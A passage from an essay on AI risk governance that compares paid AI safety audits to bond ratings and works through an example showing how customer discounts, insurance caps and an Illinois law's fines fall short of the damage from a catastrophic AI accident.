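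Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or regulators could pay auditors instead of developers, though they don't recommend any particular arrangement. An insurer that will pay the claims has good reason to want an accurate audit. But the payer's motives matter more than whether it is the party being audited. American life insurers paid for private bond ratings and still benefited from lenient ones, which reduced the capital they had to hold.

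### Harm to people who set no price

A discount was a reasonable way to deal with much of the risk in a mortgage bond, because the investor who received the extra yield also took the loss on the bond. But it did not compensate people who lost their jobs in the recession that followed, and the harm from an AI disaster could fall almost entirely on people who, like them, had received no discount.

The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $1 million a year. If the model's customers would suffer 1% of it, even perfectly informed customers would demand a discount of only $10,000 a year in total, and the other $990,000 wouldn't affect the price.

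If developers had to pay for the harm, the price would reflect more of it, because they and their insurers would have to charge for the risk. But a developer can go bankrupt, and insurance has limits. Mosaic's policy pays at most $16 million, which is 1.6% of the $1 billion in damage from one accident in this example, and it covers missed performance targets, not disasters. Illinois's largest fine, $3 million, is three times the expected yearly damage but only 0.3% of the damage from one accident.
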